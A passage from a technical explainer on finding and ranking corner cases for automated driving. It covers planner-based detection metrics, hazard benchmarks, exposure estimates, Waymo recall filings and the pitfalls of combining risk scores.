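where p comes from the true objects and q from the detected ones. PKL adds up the results for several moments. Suppose the planner gives a probability of 0.9 to stopping before a crossing and 0.1 to driving on. If a missed pedestrian reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 1.76. If a missed parked car only changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, it is 0.01. The metric therefore gives more weight to the pedestrian without anyone having to choose weights.

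Rønnestad and colleagues compared PKL with the Object Criticality Model on nuScenes, a dataset of real driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. They summarised the criticality model in a weighted F1 score, which combines weighted recall with a similar measure of false alarms. In one scene, the car turns right at a junction while two other cars pass in front of it. The researchers first added a car that wasn't there, and then separately removed the nearest real car from the detections:

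| | Weighted F1, detector A | Weighted F1, detector B | PKL, detector A | PKL, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detections | 0.693 | 0.955 | 0.68 | 3.67 |
| One false car added | 0.633 | 0.845 | 20.74 | 5.17 |
| Nearest car removed | 0.556 | 0.799 | 4.50 | 3.31 |

Higher F1 and lower PKL are better. The two metrics rank the detectors differently on the original scene. More worryingly, removing the nearest car improved detector B's PKL, because the planner's new route happened to be closer to the one it made with the true objects.

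The two metrics also disagreed beyond this scene, with a rank correlation of only 0.32 across 894 scenes without added errors. The correlation was highest, at 0.60, in scenes with at most four cars where the researchers had removed real cars from the detections. PKL reacted more strongly to false objects, and the criticality model to missed ones. Rønnestad and colleagues recommend using both.

A planner-centred metric also inherits the planner's faults. If the planner never slows down for children on the pavement, failing to detect a child there doesn't change the plan, and PKL scores the error as harmless. A team should at least use the planner that will drive its car, and recalculate the scores when that planner changes.

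### Hazards edited into real scenes

*ExceptionDrive* tests the planners themselves on nuScenes images edited with AI to add hazards, such as a pedestrian stepping out or a hole in the road, while leaving the rest of each scene unchanged. A language model reviewed the edits, and people accepted 163 of the 168 approved edits they checked. The final benchmark has 3,181 edited scenes.

The recorded driver's path is no longer safe to follow once there is a hole in it, so the researchers marked a hazard region in each scene. A planned path that entered the region scored zero for clearance. Otherwise, the score was the path's distance from the region divided by the required distance, capped at 1. For example, a path that passes half a metre from a hazard scores 0.5 if the required clearance is one metre.

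These are the results for four of the seven planners:

| Planner | Plans that entered the hazard region | Average clearance score | Average change in the planned path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.11% | 21.03% | 1.57 |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.92% | 19.64% | 2.20 |
| OmniDrive | 83.36% | 9.52% | 1.40 |
| DrivoR | 92.13% | 4.86% | 1.25 |

Even the best planner entered the hazard region in more than three-quarters of the scenes. When ST-P3 stayed out, it kept an average of 96% of the required clearance, while OmniDrive kept only 57%, so the two planners need different repairs.

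The last column also shows a weakness of metrics that measure how much a plan changes. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most when the hazard appeared, but ST-P3 was slightly safer. Some plans changed too little to avoid the hazard, and others moved in the wrong direction.

These failure rates aren't crash rates, because the planners produced one path for each scene and couldn't correct it as they got closer. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure safety over a whole drive. It also counts entering any hazard region as an equal failure, whether the region contains a pedestrian or a damaged patch of road. The results show which cases a planner fails, but engineers would still have to rate how much harm each failure could do.

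### Hazards and conditions that nobody listed

Engineers can rate only the hazards they have listed. They can make the list fairly complete by applying guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each intended behaviour. For braking, this gives no braking, too much braking and too little braking. "Too much braking" covers a car that brakes for a woman printed on a van, even if nobody has thought of that case.

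The list of triggering conditions is much harder to complete, because almost anything a camera can see might be one. Hodge and colleagues search for them automatically. One language model generates scenarios for a robot, another critiques them, and a simulator runs the improved versions. The program then varies the scenarios that came closest to failure or generates new ones. They report that this finds more hazards than the baseline methods. But the search can find only what the simulator can represent, so a simulator without steam cannot show that steam makes the car brake.

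Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which even simple simulations exposed bugs in a robot's navigation, but estimating how much harm a failure could do takes more accuracy. In the example of the robot vehicle, a simulator that assumes a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² predicts that the vehicle will stop just short of an object 40 metres away. If the real road allows only 4 m/s², the vehicle hits the object at about 26 km/h.

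Sensors are harder to simulate than brakes. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues note that realistic sensor models are very complex to develop and need a lot of computing power. Before relying on a simulated severity, a team should repeat the simulation with a range of plausible values for friction, reaction time and sensor range. If a small change in these values turns a near miss into a serious collision, the team should assign the case the higher severity until it can determine the severity on a real track.

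## What deployed systems show about frequency and harm

Engineers can use simulation to estimate how much harm an encounter would cause, but they need records of real driving to learn how often such encounters happen. Recalls and accident investigations also document failures that testing missed.

### Estimating exposure from driving data

Engineers estimate exposure mainly by counting. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) defines exposure as the expected number of encounters with a type of scenario per hour of driving. A program tags each moment of a recording with activities such as "changing lanes" and states such as "leading vehicle", then searches for the combination of tags that describes the scenario. In a cut-in, for example, another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead of the car. If the program finds 40 cut-ins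 in 200 hours at an average of 50 km/h, the exposure is 0.2 per hour, or 0.4 per 100 kilometres.

The measured frequency of cut-ins depends on how they are defined. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) treated each of about 110,000 vehicles in the highD motorway data as the automated car and found 2,992 cut-ins. The count fell to 362 when it included only cut-ins where the other vehicle was at least 5% slower and less than two seconds ahead. A team that measures its failure rate on this narrower group but multiplies it by the frequency of all cut-ins would overstate the risk about eightfold.

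Exposure also varies with the road. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) found that vehicles appeared ahead of the car less often on trips with a higher average speed, so a count from city streets doesn't apply to motorways.

Extreme versions of a scenario are too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) therefore combines the exposure to a general scenario with the probability of each concrete version of it. Engineers can estimate that probability by fitting a curve to recorded values, but the estimates for extreme values depend heavily on which curve they choose.

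Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes once every 10 kilometres, and its peak deceleration has a mean of 2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². If peak deceleration follows a normal distribution, about one braking event in 32,000 exceeds 6 m/s², so the car would meet such hard braking once every 320,000 kilometres. A logistic distribution with the same mean and standard deviation looks similar near the middle, but under it the rate is about one in 1,400, or once every 14,000 kilometres. A few hundred recorded braking events would hardly be enough to show which distribution is right.

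### When the scenario and its trigger go together

A failure often needs both a scenario and a triggering condition, such as a stationary queue and fog. Suppose a car meets the end of a queue once every 500 kilometres and drives 1% of its distance in fog. If queues and fog were independent, the car would meet a queue in fog once every 50,000 kilometres. But if fog causes queues, so that the car meets one every 100 kilometres it drives in fog, the combination occurs once every 10,000 kilometres overall. Multiplying the two averages would understate the exposure by a factor of five.

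ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for this dependence when they use exposure to argue that a risk is low, as *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains. The paper describes a Mercedes-Benz project to estimate such joint probabilities using data from customers' cars. Software would describe each manoeuvre by its type and a short equation, which takes much less storage and bandwidth than the full recording. The team had not yet chosen how to represent the joint distribution, and the paper reports no exposure figures.

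### Cut-ins around Waymo's cars

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) does have results from a fleet. It searched 25,906 short scenes from Waymo's public driving data for human drivers cutting in, either ahead of a Waymo car or ahead of another human driver:

| | Ahead of a Waymo car | Ahead of a human driver |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap on entry | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
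| Speed of the vehicle cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Time to collision | 10.2 s | 8.3 s |

The paper suggests that Waymo's cars had fewer cut-ins because they keep a longer following distance. A simpler explanation is that a typical scene contains one Waymo car and many human drivers, and the paper compares total cut-ins rather than cut-ins per vehicle.

Drivers left gaps about two metres shorter in front of a Waymo car than in front of a human-driven one, although this difference is small compared with the spread of the gaps, and the speeds also differed. If the difference is real, a team that estimates exposure from human driving would underestimate how often short gaps occur. This supports Putze and colleagues' argument that exposure depends on the system. However, the time to collision was longer in front of Waymo's cars, so the encounters were not more critical by every measure.

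### When a case has never occurred

A case that is missing from the driving records may still occur. If it happens at random at a constant rate of λ per kilometre, the probability of not meeting it in n kilometres is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is only 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After one million kilometres without the case, the upper bound is therefore three per million kilometres. That is a weak limit for a large fleet. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the American road safety regulator's notice opening an investigation, Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles (3.2 million kilometres) a week. At the upper bound, they would meet the case almost ten times a week.

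Waymo had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025. If a case had never occurred in that distance, the same fleet could still encounter it about three times a year. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* sets a maximum tolerable rate for each level of severity. A team would need to drive 300 million kilometres without a fatal case to show, by driving alone, that such cases occur less than once per 100 million kilometres.

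Like the rarity formula from Mao and colleagues, the bound gives all unseen cases the same value, so it cannot rank them. For failures, it also holds only while the software stays the same. A new release doesn't change how many school buses are on the road, but it can change how often the car fails to stop for them.

Crash records cover far more driving than a test fleet does, but a team can't estimate the rate of fatal crashes from the rate of minor ones. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) found that rates for the same scenario can differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between fatal and non-fatal crashes.

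### The heavy tail

Even if a team could estimate how often each rare case occurs, there may be too many kinds to handle individually. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that driving has a heavy tail, meaning that a huge number of events are each rare but together carry a risk too large to ignore. He compares this to a lottery, where the results of a million tickets probably don't include the grand prize, the outcome that matters most.

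Here is how the argument works with two imaginary fleets whose failures are all equally severe:

| | Few kinds of failure | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of failure | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each kind | 1 per million km | 1 per 10 billion km |
| Total rate | 10 per million km | 10 per million km |
| Total rate after fixing ten kinds | 0 | 9.999 per million km |

In the heavy-tailed fleet, almost every failure is the first of its kind. At 3.2 million kilometres a week, any particular kind would occur about once in 60 years, so a repair that prevents only that kind would prevent almost no failures.

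Many of these cases are new combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person touching a pole with a stop sign on it. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go, but if a construction worker is holding it, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign round. One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision of this sort. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car was following a police officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

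Koopman doesn't measure how heavy the tail is, and its weight depends on how engineers group the cases. A thousand kinds of debris count as one if the car stops for any large object in its lane. This is a reason to prefer repairs that work across many cases over a long list of repairs for individual cases.

Koopman sees remote assistants, people who advise a car from a distance, as the industry's main answer to cases that training did not cover. But a car will not request help when its model has high confidence in a wrong output. The assistant also needs enough time and information, and can still give the wrong answer.

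### Four recalls

American law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to NHTSA, and Waymo's filings describe several failures in some detail.

**The utility pole.** In May 2024, a Waymo car without passengers hit a wooden pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo explains that such a collision could happen when four conditions held together:

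- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole "a low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object nearby would have made the car steer clear.

The damage score was therefore only part of the problem, and Waymo corrected both the software and the map. The filing doesn't define the score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much damage a collision with the object would do. If so, the car was using its own measure of severity, which was wrong.

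American drivers generally have to stay stopped for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses but drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a software release that changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, and after the release the software sometimes classified a stopped car as being in the bus's way, so the car moved on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November.

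The violations continued. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the American accident investigation board. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026).

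In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes near San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have failed to recognise the zones or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software in June, but Rivers reports eleven more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November. Nobody was hurt in those eleven incidents, but California banned the driverless freeway service, calling it an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were present in the zones.

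The 3/n bound assumes that events are independent, but the 13 entries in April and May fell on three days, probably because cars with the same software met the same road works. If entries come in groups of about four, the bound on the number of entries rises from 3/n to about 13/n.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross. It slowed down but drove on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reduced exposure as an interim remedy by stopping its cars from driving at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads.

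### What the measures would have scored

Waymo has not published the training data or model outputs behind these failures, so the scores below are guesses from the filings:

| Failure | Rarity in the training data | Predictive uncertainty | Severity of a plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility pole | Low for poles, high for a pole inside the road edge | Low, if the software was sure of its damage score | Low at parking speed |
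| School bus, autumn 2025 | Probably low for school buses | Probably low about the bus, since the car had stopped for it | High, because children may be crossing |
| Construction zone | Low for cones, higher for closed freeway lanes | Unknown | High, because of workers and fast traffic |
| Flooded road | Probably high | Some, since the car judged the water only "potentially" too deep | High, because the car may lose control |

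It is even harder to guess whether distance to the decision boundary would have flagged these problems. It might have flagged the pole if a slightly higher damage score would have made the car avoid it. Measuring distance to a classifier's boundary would probably not have revealed the school bus problem, because that problem arose when the car decided whether to move.

Ranking scenarios by severity combined with exposure would have put school buses and construction zones near the top, since both are common and people could die. It would also have put ordinary pedestrian crossings there, and nobody could have used it to predict that a software release would cause trouble with buses in particular. The school bus case is a good reason to rerun severe, common scenarios after every release, even if the previous version passed them.

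The school bus case also fits poorly with Koopman's definition of an edge case as something the training data cover too thinly. He counts every mistake without an equipment defect as an edge case. But according to Waymo, the cars drove on because a new prediction method interacted badly with an existing feature, and more pictures of school buses might not have prevented that.

### Counting failures without counting encounters

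Outsiders can use the filings to check some assumptions about harm and frequency. Slowing down was not enough to handle deep water, and a low damage score was wrong for a utility pole. Repeated entries into closed lanes would refute the assumption that they almost never happen. But the filings don't include Waymo's earlier hazard ratings, so outsiders can't tell whether engineers misjudged a hazard or rated it correctly but failed to control it.

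The available data also don't give failure probabilities. The 12 school bus citations came within about seven weeks. At two million miles a week, that is roughly 0.9 citations per million miles. To turn this rate into a failure probability, an engineer would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met. The probability would be 1.2% if they met 1,000 and 0.012% if they met 100,000. The true number of failures is also higher than 12, because the first known incident led to no citation.

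The public record overrepresents failures that caused damage or had witnesses. NHTSA opened its school bus investigation after a single media report, and inferred from Waymo's mileage that earlier incidents were likely. A car that would misjudge a flooded road causes no incident on a dry day, and a car that enters an empty closed lane unnoticed doesn't generate a report.

These records contain almost no information about model uncertainty. An exception is the question the car in Austin sent, which suggests that its model was uncertain about the bus's signals. If so, an uncertainty score would have correctly flagged the case, but the car still passed the bus because the person who answered was wrong.

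## Combining the measures into one score

A team that has scored its corner cases on rarity, uncertainty, distance to the decision boundary and severity still needs to rank them for testing. It can add each case's scores, multiply them or take the highest, and these methods can give very different rankings.

Here are four imaginary cases for a self-driving car's camera. Every value ranges from 0 to 1, and an input on the decision boundary has a boundary nearness of 1.

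| Case | Rarity | Uncertainty | Boundary nearness | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overturned truck | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Faded speed sign | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Wheelchair user at dusk | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Cow painted on a van | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

The truck lies on its side across a motorway lane. The training data contain almost nothing like it, but the model confidently labels its pale roof as road, so its uncertainty and boundary nearness are low. These are the combined scores:

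| Rule | Truck | Sign | Wheelchair user | Cow | Truck's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.575 | Last |
| Product | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.162 | 0.038 | Last |
| Mean, with severity counted twice | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.48 | Second |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | First |
| Severity alone | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | First |

An engineer who used the mean would test a painted cow before a truck that could kill everyone in the car.

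### Putting the measures on one scale

The measures start out in different units. Rarity may be the logarithm of a density, uncertainty an entropy, distance a length in pixel values and severity an injury class. A common way to bring each of them into the range from 0 to 1 is

(value − lowest value in the test set) / (highest value − lowest value)

With this formula, a case's score depends on which other cases are in the set. Suppose the four uncertainties above came from entropies of 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7, in a test set where entropy ran from 0 to 1. The team then adds one confusing image with an entropy of 2. The four uncertainties halve, and the means become 0.525 for the truck, 0.463 for the sign, 0.575 for the wheelchair user and 0.488 for the cow. The truck moves from last to second of the four, although the truck, the model and the weights have not changed.

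Percentiles are less sensitive to a single extreme image, but they discard the size of the differences between images. In a set of harmless cases, the highest-ranked one would still get a severity of nearly 1.

Distance also has to be inverted so that a high score means a near boundary, and many formulas do this. If the largest distance is 10, the formula 1 − d/10 turns distances of 4 and 9 into 0.6 and 0.1, while 1/(1 + d) turns them into 0.2 and 0.1. Both formulas rank the cases in the same order, but when the measures are added together, the first formula's gap of 0.5 can outweigh a large difference in severity, while the second's gap of 0.1 usually can't.

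### Trading one measure against another

Under the mean, high uncertainty can offset low severity. The sign scores higher than the truck by 0.70 in uncertainty and 0.80 in boundary nearness, a total of 1.50. It scores lower by 0.65 in rarity and 0.75 in severity, a total of 1.40. The sign therefore ranks higher, even though misreading it would do much less harm.

Weights can correct this, but the result is very sensitive to them. If the other three measures keep a weight of 1, raising the weight of severity from 1 to 1.14 is enough to move the truck from last place to second. Moving it to first requires a weight above 9. A team would probably struggle to justify choosing a weight of 1 over 1.14.

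A product has a different fault, which is that a low value on any one measure pulls the whole score down. If the model became even more confident about the truck and its boundary nearness fell to 0.01, the truck's product would fall from 0.018 to 0.0018. The truck would get a lower priority even though the model's mistake had become harder to notice. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* points out that a single rating of zero can make the product zero, whatever the other ratings are.

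Multiplication is right for exposure, failure probability and severity, because the risk is zero if any of them is zero. A boundary nearness of zero doesn't make the risk zero, since a model can fail on an input far from the boundary.

Taking the maximum still ranks the truck first, but it rates the painted cow and the wheelchair user as equally serious because the cow's rarity and the wheelchair user's severity are both 0.90.

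### Double counting and the sign of rarity

Uncertainty and boundary nearness overlap, as we saw, so the sign's two scores of 0.90 may be one fact that the mean counts twice. If the team replaces the two measures by their average, the means are:

| | Truck | Sign | Wheelchair user | Cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate measures | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Uncertainty and nearness merged | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

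The truck goes from last place to joint first. A team can look for such overlaps by calculating the correlation between each pair of measures across its own cases. This is much harder with coarse ratings, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* gives that as one reason to measure real quantities instead.

A model is more likely to fail on a rare case, but it may also encounter that case less often. If a team decides that common cases matter more and replaces each rarity score with one minus its value, the faded sign ranks first with a mean of 0.675 and the truck ranks last with 0.325. No single weight can represent both effects, so the team needs separate columns for how rare a case is in the data and how often it occurs on the road.

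### Multiplying ratings

Engineers in other industries have argued about similar scores for decades. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a product or process can fail, and usually rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three ratings to get the risk priority number, and address the failure with the highest number first. *Risk Priority Number* (2014), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University, offers a weighted sum as an alternative to multiplying.

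A failure rated 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 5 for detection has a risk priority number of 50. One rated 2, 5 and 6 gets 60, so an annoyance that happens fairly often can outrank a rare failure that kills. Different failures also get the same number, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings give only 120 different products.

The deeper objection is that the ratings are ordinal, which means that they put failures in order without measuring how far apart they are. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but nobody has shown that it is twice as bad. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* lists several ways to number the same five levels, including 1 to 5 and a scale that doubles at each step. Take two failures rated only for severity and likelihood:

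| | Numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Numbered 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Very high severity, very low likelihood | 5 × 1 = 5 | 16 × 1 = 16 |
| Medium severity, low likelihood | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Which ranks first | Medium severity | Very high severity |

The ranking depends on the labels, which are set by convention. The severities in the four-case table have the same weakness if they come from injury classes, because nobody measured whether the truck case is 4.75 times as severe as the sign case.

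The car standard ISO 26262 partly solves this problem. Its severity, exposure and controllability classes are roughly logarithmic, and its lookup table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A total of 7 gives level A, 10 gives level D, and 6 or less requires only ordinary quality management. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so adding the class numbers is sound if one step up any of the three scales multiplies the risk by the same factor. That is a strong assumption about injuries, but engineers can discuss it.

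Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, rejects the numbers altogether. In the discussion below his article he calls them "nonsense", though he accepts that doing the analysis before production is better than doing nothing. One reader, William Levinson, replied that the most severe failures need attention whatever their number, and that the number aids engineering judgement but does not replace it. His reply defends careful engineers better than it defends the number, since they have to overrule it in the cases that matter most.

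A more technical reply comes from proton therapy, a cancer treatment in which physicists check each patient's plan before using it. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) used expert ratings of 44 possible failures to compare three kinds of check. Checks based on the machine's log files reduced the total risk priority number by 40.3%, physical measurements by 34.7% and a second dose calculation by 8.5%.

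An appendix sets out the criticisms, including a finding that experienced assessors' numbers varied by a factor of ten. Emert and colleagues still use the product, but they measure every kind of check against the same baseline without checks and stress that the scores are not probabilities. The shared baseline makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on the numbers assigned to the levels. Lowering one rating from the fifth level to the third is a 40% reduction if the levels run from 1 to 5 and a 75% reduction if they double at each step.

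### Risk matrices

Some engineers look up the priority in a table instead of multiplying. According to the podcast Quality during Design, the car industry's latest standard for failure analysis uses a table of severity, occurrence and detection. The best-known tables of this kind are risk matrices, with a row for each level of frequency and a column for each level of severity.

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* gives an example from the risk analyst Tony Cox, in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both would arguably count as frequent. The one-ounce spills have negligible severity and get a medium priority, while the ten-pound spill gets a high priority. But the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than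 five times as much as the other leak.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables. He found that they can do worse than a random order when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events are also the rarest. To see how, take a matrix that calls anything below 0.5 "low", and suppose that the probability and severity of every hazard add up to 0.75:

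| | Probability | Severity | Actual risk | Matrix priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard X | 0.40 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.14 | Low |
| Hazard Y | 0.60 (high) | 0.15 (low) | 0.09 | Medium |

Under these conditions, every medium-priority hazard has a smaller risk than every low-priority hazard. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains the result, notes that such negative correlations are quite common. Corner cases probably show the same pattern, since drivers meet far more faded signs than overturned trucks.

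### Relevance-weighted overlap

In 2023, Breitenstein and colleagues merged several measures into one score for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They started from intersection over union, the measure of overlap from the fog experiments, and gave each wrong pixel i a weight w(i):

weighted overlap = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of w(i) over the wrong pixels)

If a network labels 100 pixels of a class correctly and gets 20 wrong, the ordinary overlap is 100/120 = 0.83. If each wrong pixel has a weight of 3, the weighted overlap is 100/160 = 0.63.

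The weight combines five criteria, each on a scale from 0 to 2:

- how many people and cyclists are nearby in the image
- how unsure the network is about the pixel
- how unusual the predicted class is at that position in the image
- how soon a car at 50 km/h would reach the object
- how costly it is to confuse the two classes

These cover three of the four measures in this section, with uncertainty in the second criterion, a form of rarity in the third and severity mainly in the last two. The weight is

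w(i) = (λ₁ω₁(i) + … + λ₅ω₅(i)) / 5

where ω₁ to ω₅ are the criteria and λ₁ to λ₅ are factors that the team sets by hand. The factors average 2, so a pixel with 0.5 on every criterion has a weight of 1.

The costs come from a matrix with four categories: drivable surface, fixed objects, vehicles and other non-human road users, and vulnerable people such as pedestrians. Breitenstein and colleagues based its values on an injury scale and the financial cost of accidents. Labelling a person as drivable road has the highest cost, followed by mistakes such as labelling a car as road. Breitenstein and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted cost matrix exists.

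They tested the score on a network trained on Cityscapes:

| Images | Ordinary overlap | Weighted overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole validation set | 80.23% | 80.35% |
| Hand-picked corner cases | 74.12% | 72.33% |
| One image with part of a person relabelled as road | 60.67% | 56.03% |

The weights made almost no difference on ordinary images and lowered the score on corner cases, as intended. For the last row, the researchers edited the network's output to simulate a missed person. The ordinary overlap stayed close to the 61.47% average for a single image, while the weighted one was more than four points lower. They give no weighted score for the image before the edit, so part of that gap may not be due to the missed person.

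Among six types of corner case, the weights lowered the overlap most for changes to the whole scene, from 54.06% to 48.98%, and slightly raised it for unusual objects. But each type had only three images. In one of the images with unusual objects, a crowded scene with a dog and a pushchair, the overlap fell by 3.55 points, which suggests that a different choice of images could have changed the order of the types.

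The formula also has some of the problems of the four-case table. It gives a wrong pixel less weight when the network is confident, so a confidently missed pedestrian counts for less than one the network was unsure about. And a nearby group of pedestrians gets a high weight from the crowd, distance and cost terms all at once.

### Learning the weights from failures

A team can also calculate the weights from failures it already knows about. Srinivasan and Raphael (2026), in *RiskBlend*, did this for a problem like the one with Waymo's school buses, where a new release fails on something the previous one handled correctly. Their method gives each input four signals:

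- **History:** how close the input is to known examples of errors that the update introduced.
- **Prediction shift:** how much the predicted probability changed between the two versions.
- **Boundary shift:** half prediction shift, and half a score for inputs that changed class or moved while close to the boundary.
- **Neighbourhood change:** how much the 15 nearest training examples differ between the versions.

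For example, if the probability falls from 0.7 to 0.4, the prediction shift is 0.3 and the class changes.

RiskBlend scales the signals to run from 0 to 1 and adds them with weights. To set the weights, it ranks a labelled validation set by each signal alone, calculates the APFD of that ranking, and squares it:

weight of a signal = its APFD² / sum of APFD² over the four signals

Suppose the APFDs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 2.12, so the weights are 0.38, 0.38, 0.12 and 0.12. The last two signals are no better than random order, but together they still get almost a quarter of the total weight.

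Srinivasan and Raphael used four sets of tabular data, five kinds of classifier and four kinds of update, which makes 80 combinations. RiskBlend had the highest average APFD in all of them, with margins over the next-best method from 0.003 to 0.317. These are some of the results:

| Data | Classifier | Update | RiskBlend | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card defaults | Nearest neighbours | Some additional, altered training data | 0.900 | 0.583 |
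| Hospital readmissions | Decision tree | New features | 0.805 | 0.547 |
| Hospital readmissions | Logistic regression | Different preprocessing | 0.984 | 0.956 |
| Personal incomes | Naive Bayes | Different preprocessing | 0.999 | 0.996 |

The advantage was smallest where the classifier's probabilities were already informative. On the income data as a whole, the effect size against Gini was negligible. Srinivasan and Raphael also report that the method works less well when the update introduces very few errors, so it is weaker for the updates a safety team would prefer.

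The comparison leaves out a simple baseline. With two classes, an update can introduce an error only where the predicted class changes, so a team could test those inputs first, in random order. If a share q of the predictions change, this rule has an APFD of 1 − q/2. New errors made up about 14% of the credit card data. If the update corrected as many errors as it introduced, q would be 28% and the APFD 0.86, the same as RiskBlend's average on those data. On the bank marketing data, where new errors made up 3.6%, the same assumption gives 0.96, which again matches RiskBlend's average. Much of RiskBlend's advantage over Gini, which uses only the new version, may therefore come simply from comparing the two versions.

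The study also counts prediction shift twice. It received the second-highest average weight, 0.28, because it finds errors well on its own, but it is also half of the boundary shift. Removing prediction shift raised the APFD by 0.003 to 0.023, while removing the boundary shift lowered it by 0.033 to 0.075. Weights based on how well each signal does alone can't correct for overlap. A team should instead remove signals one at a time, or fit all the weights together.

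Setting the weights this way requires known failures, and a team has few of those for new kinds of corner case. APFD also ignores severity, so a signal that finds nine misread signs early gets more weight than a signal that finds one undetected child early. The team could use the weighted version of APFD instead, but if only two of its hundred known failures are severe, those two would largely determine the weights.

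### Severity first

A team can avoid a single sum by sorting cases into severity tiers and using the other measures only within each tier. Wheeler recommends a strict version, in which engineers write the severity, occurrence and detection ratings side by side as a three-digit code and sort by that code. A failure coded 511 comes before one coded 455 because its severity rating is higher. This method uses only the order of the ratings, so replacing the numbers with others in the same order can't change the result.

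Sorting the four cases into two tiers and ranking them by uncertainty within each tier gives the order wheelchair user, truck, sign, cow. The truck's tier keeps it above the two minor cases, but its low uncertainty places it below the wheelchair user.

The weakness is that no amount of exposure can move a case into a higher tier. One of Wheeler's readers asked whether 799 or 811 is the higher risk. The code ranks 811 higher, even though a case coded 811 almost never happens and one coded 799 is slightly less severe but almost certain to happen and very hard to detect.

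Another reader, Tom Hopper, uses only three classes: injury or death, dissatisfied customers, and effects that customers hardly notice. Broad classes make a reversal less likely because the differences between them are usually large. They also suit hazard analysis, which gives many corner cases the same rating anyway. But Hopper still sorts by risk priority number within each class, so multiplication causes the same problems there.

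### Pareto ranking

Pareto ranking requires no weights. One case dominates another if it scores at least as high on every measure and higher on at least one. Cases that no other case dominates form the Pareto front and rank first.

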